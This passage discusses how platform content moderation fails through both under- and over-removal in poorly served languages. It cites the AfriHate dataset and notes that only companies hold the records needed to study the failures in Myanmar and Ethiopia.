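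Moderation can also fail by removing too much. AfriHate, which presents a collection of hate speech in 15 African languages, notes documented cases in the Global South where platforms failed to moderate at all, and others where they censored harmless posts because of keywords taken out of context.

To find out how much language contributed to the failures in Myanmar or Ethiopia, an investigator would need similar posts in well-served and poorly served languages, with records of how the classifier, ranking system and human moderators handled each one. Usually only the company has those records.
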